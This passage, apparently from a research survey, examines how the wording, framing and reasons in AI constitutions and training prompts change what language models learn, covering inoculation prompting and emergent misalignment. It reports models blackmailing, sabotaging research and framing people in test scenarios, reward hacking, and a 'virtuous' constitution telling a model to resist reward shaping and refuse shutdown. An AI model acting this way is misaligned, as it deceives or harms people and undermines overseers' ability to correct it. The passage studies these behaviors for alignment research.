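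$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains both the public's constitution and Anthropic's. The public's has 75 principles, Anthropic's has 58, and about half of the concepts overlap. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. They are also more likely than Anthropic's to encourage good behavior rather than discourage bad behavior. About a dozen of Anthropic's principles, some general and some specific, are identical or nearly identical to ones that Kundu and colleagues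 tested.

Participants had written most of their statements as rules, but the judge in Constitutional AI needs a way to compare two answers. Huang and colleagues therefore reworded the statements by hand, changing as little as they could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." That change seems harmless, but others were larger. One participant's statement, "Never sexually harass," became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced an outright ban with a comparison based on how users would see the response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such choices affect how well the principles represent what the public wanted.

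The researchers also merged statements that made the same point. This affects training because the judge gets one randomly chosen principle at a time, so repeating an idea gives it more weight. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. It also has four principles about people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds, which would guide about 7 percent of the harmlessness comparisons. In the public constitution, similar ideas count roughly once, a difference that comparing only the lists of ideas would miss.

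The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. On many measures the two models were hard to tell apart. The last two rows show Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
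| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points means that people would choose one model over the other about 53 percent of the time, and this gap was barely statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues describe the score as harmlessness in their text, which would make higher scores better, but label it "harmfulness" in their table.

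The clearest measured difference was in social bias. Huang and colleagues tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. They suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the comparatively large drop in disability bias.

That explanation is a little hard to believe. Only one principle in 75 mentions disability, so it would have guided just over 1 percent of the harmlessness comparisons, and few of those can have involved disability. The public constitution has several principles about fairness, impartiality and equal treatment, and these seem more likely to have caused a drop in every category. The nine results also come from one pair of models, so they aren't independent.

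The models' political leanings hardly differed, but the model with the public constitution matched every political group's survey answers slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more willing to answer questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. Both tendencies fit the public's emphasis on objectivity. However, two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written questions to bring out differences, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

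Using the same seeds doesn't show whether the constitutions' content caused the differences. Once the training data differ, two runs can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the data's content, and another seed might have widened or closed the gap in bias. A third model, trained on a paraphrase of Anthropic's constitution, would have helped a lot. If it had differed from the model trained on the original wording as much as the public's model did, the content of the public's principles would have been a poor explanation.

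The design may also have understated some effects. Both models trained on the same harmful prompts, which gave the judge few chances to apply principles such as those about clear explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the constitution in future. They didn't measure how well either model followed its own principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

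### Four ethical theories

Newer research has tried constitutions that disagree more sharply. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four, each with ten articles:

- The *consequentialist* constitution judges actions by their results.
- The *deontological* one is based on duties that hold whatever the results.
- The *virtuous* one tells the AI to pursue its own rational excellence and to treat instructions as things to evaluate, not commands.
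- The *subordinate* one tells the AI to accept human authority and serve the goals that people set. It draws on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave".

Two language models were given the articles without titles or labels and rated how well each set fitted the theories. Their ratings matched what the researchers intended.

The experiment used only the first half of Constitutional AI, without a judge or a preference model. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful but not safe. It then answered harmful requests, and a much larger model criticized and revised each answer using one of the constitutions. When the request was how to ruin a coworker's reputation, all four versions of the answer ended in a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer warned of damage to the whole team, and the deontological one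 appealed to the coworker's "inviolable dignity and rights".

For each constitution, the researchers trained three versions of the small model, each on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. One version used a mixture of harmful requests, one used only requests related to harassment, and one used only requests related to illegal acts. This made twelve models, each trained once.

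They then asked every model whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism), deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority. None of the training examples were of this kind. The researchers measured the shift in agreement from the model they had started with:

$$\Delta_{ij} = r_{ij} - r_{\text{start},\,j}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the percentage of responses in which model $i$ agrees with outlook $j$, and $r_{\text{start},\,j}$ is the same percentage for the starting model. A model's *constitutional voice* is the shift toward its own outlook minus the average shift toward the other three:

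$$V_i = \Delta_{i,\,\text{own}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq \text{own}} \Delta_{ij}$$

For example, the consequentialist model trained on mixed requests agreed with utilitarianism 82 percent of the time, up from 61 percent. Its agreement fell by 50 points with deontology, 21 with virtue ethics and 13.3 with deference, an average fall of 28.1. Adding the 21-point rise for utilitarianism to that average gives a voice of 49.1 points.

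| Constitution | Voice, mixed requests | Voice, harassment only | Voice, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | +49.1 | +45.1 | +22.6 |
| Deontological | +20.4 | +44.1 | +30.9 |
| Subordinate | +16.7 | +8.0 | −0.7 |
| Virtuous | −0.4 | +9.3 | −2.6 |

A model can have a positive voice without moving toward its constitution. The deontological model trained on mixed requests agreed with deontology 63 percent of the time, as often as before. Its voice is positive only because it agreed less with everything else, especially utilitarianism. But with the narrower sets of requests, agreement with deontology rose by more than 30 points. The consequentialist models moved most toward their own theory in all three cases.

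The other two constitutions had no similarly consistent effect. The starting model already agreed with 93 percent of the statements about virtue, so the virtuous models had almost no room to increase their agreement. A similar ceiling in the medical experiment with system prompts would have hidden most of any gain in beneficence.

The subordinate model trained on mixed requests mostly hedged. It agreed with deference only a third of the time and explicitly rejected it just 5 percent of the time, but it rejected almost nothing else either. The two subordinate models trained on narrower requests became more deferential, but their agreement with deontology rose even more. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. The statement about duties that hold regardless of the consequences didn't distinguish a duty to the moral law, which is what Kant meant, from a duty to a boss. One subordinate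 model agreed with it because it was there to fulfill the duties "assigned to me".

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse harmful requests in the language of an ethical theory can give a model that theory's wider outlook. The results for the two opposed theories are strong evidence that the content of a constitution can affect the trained model. Each model was trained only once, but three consequentialist models trained on different sets of requests all moved in the same direction, as did two of the three deontological ones. The shifts are several times larger than the differences Fraser and colleagues found between seeds, although they measured harmful answers.

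How deep the change goes is less clear. The revised answers contained ethical theory as well as refusals. One of the deontological answers stated that the rightness of actions "does not depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes", which is close to a definition of deontology. A model trained on hundreds of answers in this style could agree with a similar statement in a questionnaire without generalizing very far. A harder test would use dilemmas in which the theories recommend different actions, and check what the model does when nobody mentions ethics.

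The same models also took a test of 240 harmful requests. The starting model gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of them.

| Constitution | Harmful answers, mixed requests | Harmful answers, harassment only | Harmful answers, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

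Every constitution made the model far safer, but most of the drop in harm came simply from training on refusals. With mixed training requests, the choice of constitution changed harm by at most 11.4 points, or 3.4 points if the subordinate constitution is left out. Training on harassment requests alone instead of mixed requests raised harm by 11 to 20 points, whatever the constitution. At least for this kind of safety, developers may need to give more thought to the training requests than to the constitution's wording.

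Del Pinal and colleagues stress that the ranking of the constitutions changed with the training requests. For example, the consequentialist model was the safest of the four after training on harassment alone. That lead is only 3.5 points between models trained once each, so it could easily be chance. The subordinate constitution's last place is more convincing, because it came last in all three columns.

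The test also counts only refusals. The virtuous constitution did best with mixed requests, but it includes instructions to resist being shaped by reward signals and to refuse a shutdown that is meant to humiliate the AI. A developer who wants to be able to correct a model would probably not consider those instructions safe.

In Kundu and colleagues' earlier work, a general principle had much effect only on a very large model, but Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, learned distinct ethical outlooks from about a thousand examples. The methods differ, since Mistral imitated answers that a much larger model had revised, while Kundu and colleagues' preference models had to infer a pattern from verdicts. So small models can learn a constitution's content when a stronger model has already turned it into examples, but these results don't show whether they could now learn it from verdicts alone.

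### The order of the principles

None of these training experiments changed the order of the principles. Order couldn't have mattered in most of them, because they used one principle at a time.

Each constitution in the experiment with the four ethical theories kept its articles in a fixed order, which could have affected the results. The larger model's critiques often cite several articles at once, so it evidently used more than one, but it may have given more weight to the first few. If so, the revised answers would rely more on those articles, and the small model would learn the same emphasis. Judges do sometimes score answers differently when their criteria are reordered.

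Researchers could look for an effect of article order with little compute before training any models. They would shuffle the articles, have the larger model revise the same answers again, and count how often its critiques cite each article. If how often an article is cited depends on its position, the next step would be to train several models on each order and compare them. If neither the citations nor the revised answers change, order would have little effect on this kind of training.

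## Does a trained model change when the same principles are worded differently?

Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would compare models trained on several paraphrases of one constitution, with several seeds for each paraphrase, so there is no good estimate of how much wording alone changes a trained model's behavior.

Cost is the obvious reason, as *C3AI* points out. Even Bai and colleagues, who rewrote some of their principles, published no such comparison. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) counts the sensitivity of AI judges to prompt wording as established. But it says that training on several wordings of a rubric, so that a model can't exploit the loopholes in any one of them, is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

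The closest evidence comes from experiments that change a few words, the style of the rules, or the reasons behind them. Most of these changes also alter what the rules require, at least slightly, and most results come from one training run per version.

### Seven extra words

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the smallest edit, in *RubricOpt*. Their rubric had eight pairs of clauses, each stating what to prefer and what to avoid, and they changed only the pair about facts.

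| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer | claims grounded in the given information or "common knowledge" | claims grounded in the given information or "explicitly sourced common knowledge" |
| Avoid | "invented facts or unsupported assertions" | "invented facts, unsupported assertions, or inferences from vague common knowledge" |

Training used *direct preference optimization*, which takes pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. These marks came from an existing dataset, not from the rubric. The rubric appeared only in the training prompts, less and less often, and was absent for the last tenth of training. Editing the rubric could therefore change only what the model learned from each pair.

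Chen and colleagues started from a small Qwen model that had already had one round of this training. They gave two copies a second round, one with the original rubric and the other with the edited one. Everything else was the same, including the seed, and they tested both copies without any rubric.

| Test | Before the second round | Original rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 14.96% | 18.05% | 17.80% |
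| MATH-Hard, mathematics | 64.18% | 63.82% | 63.72% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against an older model | 53.0% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |

The two copies score within a quarter of a point of each other on the three tests scored in percentages. They differ by 0.4 on MT-Bench, but the second round with the unchanged rubric lowered that score by 0.5, so a change this large can happen without the edit. Chen and colleagues also used feedback from some of the test questions to choose the edit, which would tend to favor the edited version.

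This is weak evidence that small edits don't matter, partly because the method may not respond much to the rubric's content either. In a shorter pilot, Chen and colleagues trained one model with a criterion about valid reasoning and another with a criterion about clear organization. The two criteria differ completely in content but are within one token of each other in length. On 500 problems from a test of multistep reasoning, with four attempts at each, 17 problems were solved only by the first model and 6 only by the second. That gap of 2.2 percentage points was the largest on any of the four tests. If replacing the criterion has such a small effect, the effect of paraphrasing it would be very hard to detect.

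### Rewording rules in the middle of training

Wording has a more direct influence when a judge uses the rubric to assign rewards. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it credit anyway. A judge is less likely to make this mistake with a criterion that reads "asks for the patient's location" than with one that reads "considers the patient's location."

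Such mistakes are common. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted the part of each that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion 82 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70 percent. A model trained on these rewards can learn to write vague remarks instead of the required question.

Fan and Yoon's remedy was to revise the rubric during training. After each stage, a language model looked at recent answers and proposed a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. They accepted the new wording only if it made the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judgments and a separate review confirmed that the requirement hadn't changed. They also gave more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained kept failing. On one set of health conversations, they revised 45 percent of the 10,448 criteria, and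 the average criterion grew from 41 to 46 words.

The revisions seem to have helped. With the full method, a small Qwen model scored 13.02 on a hard set of health questions. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights, the score was 3.17 points lower, and the wording accounted for more of that loss than the weights did. On a test with dental X-rays, freezing both lowered the score by 4.40 points, but the weights accounted for more of the loss.

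They then took the final, polished rubric and trained a fresh model on it from the beginning.

| Training | Health questions | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5 percent of the full method's gain on the health questions and 21 percent on the X-rays. It did worse than ordinary training with a fixed judge. Fan and Yoon suggest that much of the benefit came from matching the rubric to the errors the model was making at the time. If so, the effect of a wording depends on when it is used, and a clarification that helps a model late in training may do little at the start. Each score comes from a single seed, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

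Fan and Yoon kept the rewordings that corrected the judge's verdicts, so they selected for an effect. A paraphrase written without looking at the judge's mistakes would probably have a smaller effect.

### "I am" or "whenever"

The experiment closest to the direct test varied the style of a whole constitution. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models that avoid large gambles with money and other resources. (The idea is that a misaligned but cautious AI might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people instead of risking a rebellion.) Their constitutions defined the right amount of caution with a formula for how much the model should value $x$ dollars:

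$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Under this formula, a coin flip for \$100 is worth about as much as a guaranteed \$38. A model that has learned the rule should choose a guaranteed \$39 over the flip, but choose the flip over a guaranteed \$37. It should also accept a good bet, such as a 75 percent chance of \$600 over a guaranteed \$5.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the constitution by combining three choices. The rules were either *declarative*, such as "I am risk-averse", or *procedural*, such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by" followed by a step to take. Each version had zero, two or four worked examples, and half the versions also listed values of the formula for various amounts of money.

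They trained four models, two Qwen and two Google Gemma, on each version. They used a form of context distillation in which the model wrote its own answers to open-ended decision problems and a frozen copy of it served as the teacher. The main test was a menu of gambles, a format they kept out of the training problems.

For each model, this design compares six declarative constitutions with six procedural ones, so an odd phrase in one version affects the result less than it would in a comparison of two texts. It isn't a substitute for repeated seeds, because the versions within each style still share much of their text.

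The declarative style led to more correct choices in all four models, with an especially large effect on the bigger Gemma model. Adding more worked examples usually made the results worse, and the list of values helped some models and hurt others. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than any of these textual choices. The consistent direction across four models suggests that style matters, but if it had no effect, all four results would still go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and models from the same family may well respond alike.

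The procedural and declarative styles also differ somewhat in meaning. A procedural rule has a trigger, and a model might not apply the rule in situations that don't match it. A declarative statement like "I am risk-averse" describes a lasting preference that applies everywhere. Dhoot and colleagues favor a similar explanation, in which the declarative sentence is evidence about what kind of character the model is.

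The timing of the test could also exaggerate the difference. The Gemma models hardly changed for the first couple of million tokens of training and then improved sharply. If one style only makes that improvement start earlier, a test partway through it would show a large gap between models that might have performed equally well after more training.

All four models followed the constitution readily when it was in their system prompt, but the Qwen models learned much less from the training than the Gemma models did. A developer who tested a new wording only as a prompt would have missed this difference.

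### Positive and negative principles

Advice on how to phrase principles often starts with *C3AI* because it studied framing both before and after training. Its findings from the two stages seem to conflict.

In the first part, an untrained judge, Llama 3 8B, chose between pairs of answers using one principle at a time. The researchers used 185 principles and 1,800 conversations for which people's choices were available. They separated positive principles, which favor something desirable ("Choose the response that is most reliable"), from negative ones, which avoid something undesirable ("least unreliable"). They also separated principles about traits, such as being reliable, from principles about behavior, such as not giving advice.

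The odds that the judge agreed with people were 1.27 times as high with positive principles as with negative ones, and 0.95 times as high with principles about traits as with principles about behavior. The first result is a 27 percent increase in the odds of agreement, not in its probability, though *C3AI* describes it as making agreement 27 percent more likely. If the judge agrees with people 55 percent of the time under negative principles, positive ones would raise that to about 61 percent. From the same 55 percent baseline, writing about traits instead of behavior would lower agreement by about one percentage point.

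Even a six-point difference may have little to do with framing. The researchers labeled existing principles as positive or negative instead of writing each one both ways, so the two groups cover different subjects. Principles about avoiding medical and financial advice had some of the lowest agreement, at about 51 percent, where guessing gives 50. Most conversations don't involve medicine or finance, so these principles would help the judge little however they were phrased.

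In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned two models on 11,230 conversations. They trained one using 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and the other using only 15 of them, which they selected by finding principles that led the judge to similar choices and removing the redundant ones. Another judge then used each of the 58 principles separately to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

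The trained model won 45.9 percent of these comparisons with the reduced set and 45.5 percent with the full set. Dropping three-quarters of the principles didn't visibly worsen the results, which makes sense if many of them were near-duplicates. But both figures are below 50 percent, which means that, averaged over the principles, the judge slightly preferred the answers from before the training. Neither model had improved by this measure.

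Both models look better on separate safety tests. On a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, the score rose from 0.447 before training to 0.580 with the full set and 0.679 with the reduced set. The full set did very slightly better on a test of harmful requests. There was only one run of each, so the reduced set's lead on jailbreaks may not be real.

The trained models also did better on negative principles, the opposite of the first part's result. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, including ones against aggression and against giving medical advice, while eight of the ten with the lowest were positive, including one about putting humanity first. *C3AI* suggests that models handle concrete prohibitions better than abstract ideals because they follow rules rigidly.

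A simpler explanation is that all the training conversations came from a harmlessness dataset, where a good answer mostly avoids something. A model therefore gets plenty of training in not being aggressive and very little in benefiting humanity. A negative principle about ethical sensitivity had the lowest win rate, which also suggests that a principle's subject matters more than its framing.

The two parts don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure different things. The first tests whether a judge that applies a principle picks the answers people like, and the second tests whether training made a model's own answers fit the principle better. Neither shows what would happen if a developer wrote one principle as both a goal and a prohibition and trained a model on each version.

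### Reasons in the training answers

Adding reasons to a principle changes it more than paraphrasing does, and can have a much bigger effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing a person for a crime. On average, it took such an action 22 percent of the time.

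They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which it faced similar temptations and didn't give in. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

Next, they used context distillation, adding a few sentences about good conduct to the system prompt. Again they kept only transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. The model therefore acted well in both datasets, but in the second it spent more of each answer on its ethical obligations. In one example, a model that could falsify performance data explains why that would be deceptive, then decides to object to the unfair performance measure through proper channels. With the best version of the added sentences, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

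Kutasov and colleagues tried seven versions of a short text. Six each covered a single idea, such as honesty, transparency, or deference to human decisions. The seventh, which combined all six, was the most effective. Because the versions differed in content, the comparison doesn't test the effect of paraphrasing the same principles. It does show that a short text can have a large effect on a trained model that never reads it, because the text changes the answers the model learns from.

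A check with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent. Data also worked when its subject was quite different from the test. In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the transcripts about temptations.

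Claude produced the advice in several steps, and the researchers left out two of them, one at a time, to see which mattered.

| How Claude made the advice data | Misaligned behavior after training |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Without improving the user's question | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answer by the constitution | 19% |

Without the rewriting step, training on the data was hardly better than no training, even though Claude had written the first drafts under a system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution.

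The drop from 19 to 1 percent may come partly from the act of rewriting the answers, rather than from the constitution's text. To isolate the text's effect, Claude would also have to rewrite the answers without the constitution, or with a paraphrase of it. The drop is unlikely to be chance, since it is about twice as large as the biggest variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found for harmful answers, though they studied a different behavior and model.

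Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing framing when they taught Claude its constitution through synthetic documents. Some documents presented a trait as what Anthropic wants from Claude, some as what Claude tends to do, and some as what Claude prefers. These framings can teach different things, since a model could learn that Anthropic wants honesty without learning that it is honest.

The conclusions are about format rather than framing. Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations did under every framing, but the advantage was less clear on open-ended questions, which are closer to behavior. Even if one framing had taught the content much better than another, that wouldn't show that the models behaved differently.

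### Reasons in the constitution

Khursheed and colleagues put the reasons for the rules in the constitution itself. They wrote three versions, each with five rules that told the model to prefer certain cheeses, favor America, tell the truth, refuse to help with serious harm, and not cheat on tests of its behavior. One stated the rules without reasons, one presented them as assigned, and one based them on American interests.

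The training worked, at least for the two preferences that gpt-oss-20b didn't already have. Whichever constitution the researchers used, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. The models also learned the reasons for these choices. When asked to explain them, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with value-based rules cited benefits to America.

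Their behavior otherwise hardly differed. On scenarios like the ones Kutasov and colleagues used, the models with bare and assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the model with value-based rules did so about as often as the original. This is only slight evidence in favor of giving reasons.

The researchers then trained the three models further with rewards for breaking some of the rules. The models ended up giving harmful answers about equally often, although a model that obeys a rule because it understands the reason might be expected to resist such training longer. None was consistently better at keeping its preferences. The model with assigned rules did better in one variation of the experiment, but not in the others.

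Another result helps explain this. Training on a constitution slowed the models in learning to give harmful answers, but a constitution without any rule against harm slowed them about as much. Since removing the whole rule made little difference to this measure, changing the reason attached to it would probably not make much either. The original model also already refused every plainly worded harmful request, so a better reason could not improve the results on those requests.

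Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used one model of one size, and they repeated the later training but ran character training only once for each constitution. Seed variation at that stage could be hiding a moderate effect of reasons.

According to Khursheed and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues found that models were less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it when the rule came with an explanation of the values behind it than when it was given alone. Khursheed and colleagues looked for the same kind of excuse after their later training and found it about as often with every constitution.

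### Why reasons helped in one study and not in the other

Giving reasons cut misbehavior from 15 to 3 percent in one of the two main studies and did almost nothing in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies put the reasons in different places.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on transcripts in which the model worked through why sabotage or blackmail would be wrong and then acted on that conclusion. Training rewarded the whole sequence, so Claude could repeat it when it met a new temptation. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, the reason was a sentence in the source text. The models learned it well enough to repeat it when asked, but explaining a choice afterward is a different skill from using the reason to make the choice.

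The comparison groups also differed. Kutasov and colleagues compared answers that had a lot of ethical reasoning with answers that had little. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20b wrote all the training answers and was instructed to consider the constitution as it reasoned, so even the model with bare rules learned from examples of careful reasoning. All three models therefore practiced connecting a request to a rule. Only the justification for the rule varied, and a justification may add little once a model has had this practice.

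The quality of the reasons probably also matters. An explanation of why deception wrongs people can help a model recognize a new kind of deception. The claim that harmful answers would damage the world's trust in American AI is less useful, because it doesn't help a model decide which answers are harmful. Khursheed and colleagues chose this reason as a test case, not as a recommendation, and a constitution with better reasons might have had a larger effect.

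An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the constitution and the training answers independently. Researchers would write one constitution with reasons and one without, then generate two sets of training answers from each, one that spells out ethical reasons and one that doesn't. If the constitution's reasons matter only when they appear in the answers, the two models trained on answers without reasons should behave alike. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer who adds reasons to a constitution would be wise to check that they appear in a sample of the training answers.

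## Can one sentence in the training prompts change what a model learns?

Reasons written into the training answers changed what Claude learned. A sentence in the training prompts can also change what a model learns, even when the answers stay the same. The best evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train a model with an instruction that permits or requests an unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction after training. Models trained this way often misbehave less afterward than models trained on the same answers without the instruction.

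### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Two groups introduced the technique independently in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers teaches a model both habits. But when the researchers included "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training and left it out during testing, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

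Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training has less to correct. For each next word $w$, fine-tuning lowers this loss:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(w \mid c, x)$$

Here $c$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the question plus the answer so far. Suppose a model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.9 when instructed to speak Spanish (both figures are invented). The instruction reduces the loss on that word from 4.6 to 0.1, so training does little to teach the model to speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

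The same method works on a more serious problem called *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this spread with three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behavior. The prompt's content mattered, since one about a model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort" also worked, while a similar-looking placebo that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

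The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested four unwanted behaviors: writing code that only passes the visible tests, relying on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users who are wrong, and insulting people. In each case, a suitable instruction reduced the behavior without much loss of the intended skill. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did much worse. The researchers averaged most results over at least five training runs, far more than most experiments on principles.

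Wichers and colleagues also found a way to predict which instructions will work. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behavior before training, the better it usually protected against that behavior, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. The method failed on a Qwen model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, because no instruction brought out the behavior.

### From forbidding to permitting

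Both groups trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and may discover *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Models trained with a system prompt that presented hacking as acceptable still hacked, but didn't become broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this worked more reliably than the study's other remedies. Models that were forbidden to hack took longer to start, but were more misaligned once they had learned to.

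Two groups have since repeated parts of the experiment on open models, using prompts taken or adapted from the original. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reported their results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and Jose and Stastny used Llama 3.3 70B. The table arranges the wordings from forbidding to requesting. The first row uses a different measure, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

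| Stance | Content of the system prompt | Study | Misalignment after learning to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | A description of the hacks and a request not to use them | Golechha and colleagues | 4.0 to 6.4 percent in four of the worst runs |
| Neutral | A description of the hacks, with no instruction about using them | Jose and Stastny | 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Permits | The same description, with passing the grading script as the "only goal" | Jose and Stastny | Similar to models that never hacked |
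| Requests | The same description, then "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" | Jose and Stastny | Similar to models that never hacked |

The last prompt also gives the reason that hacking will help the developers test their training tasks, and it calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

Jose and Stastny's results support the original finding, but there was little misalignment to prevent. Excluding a blackmail test, learning to hack under the neutral prompt raised Llama's score only from 0.265 to 0.298. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation. In an online discussion of their study, a reader pointed out that the prompt requesting hacks had produced the highest average misalignment. Golechha and colleagues replied that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Their models didn't become consistently misaligned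 under the forbidding prompt either, so the experiment was a poor test of any remedy.

The wordings in the table differ in meaning. A model that hacks is disobeying a prompt that forbids hacking but obeying one that requests it, so it would be strange if the model learned the same thing from training under both. These experiments are good evidence that a short text can have a large effect on what a model learns from the same tasks and rewards, but they are not evidence that training is sensitive to paraphrase.

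### Paraphrased inoculation prompts

A few other experiments come much closer to testing paraphrase. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under several short prompts. "You are malicious" and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" both reduced broad misalignment to almost zero, but "You are evil" had much less effect. The words are close in meaning, but "malicious" more clearly implies an intent to harm someone, so it may better describe handing over insecure code without a warning.

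In a math task used by Wichers and colleagues, the user proposes a correct solution and the model learns to praise it, which also teaches the model to agree with wrong solutions. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. They conclude that the method can be brittle. However, the two verbs may not be equivalent here. Most prompts that asserted that the user was right, or told the model to act as if the user was, worked well, while an instruction to *say* the user was right worked poorly, and "respond" is closer to "say" than "behave" is.

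The specific words in a training prompt sometimes seem to matter more than their meaning. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. When they trained a fresh copy on the numbers, the share of answers in which it named the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 10 to 25 percent, an effect called subliminal learning. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did a short paraphrase, "You really love owls." A prompt about *hating* owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not.

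The first prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out the unwanted behavior, so the researchers kept the strongest of ten rephrasings, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." Because they chose this prompt for its strength, it doesn't show how much a typical paraphrase would change the result.

### Thousands of paraphrases at once

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, compared a single fixed training prompt with a mix of thousands of rephrasings. They suspected that if the same sentence appears in every training example, the model may learn to show *all* its new habits only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence would then suppress the good habits along with the bad ones, whatever the sentence meant.

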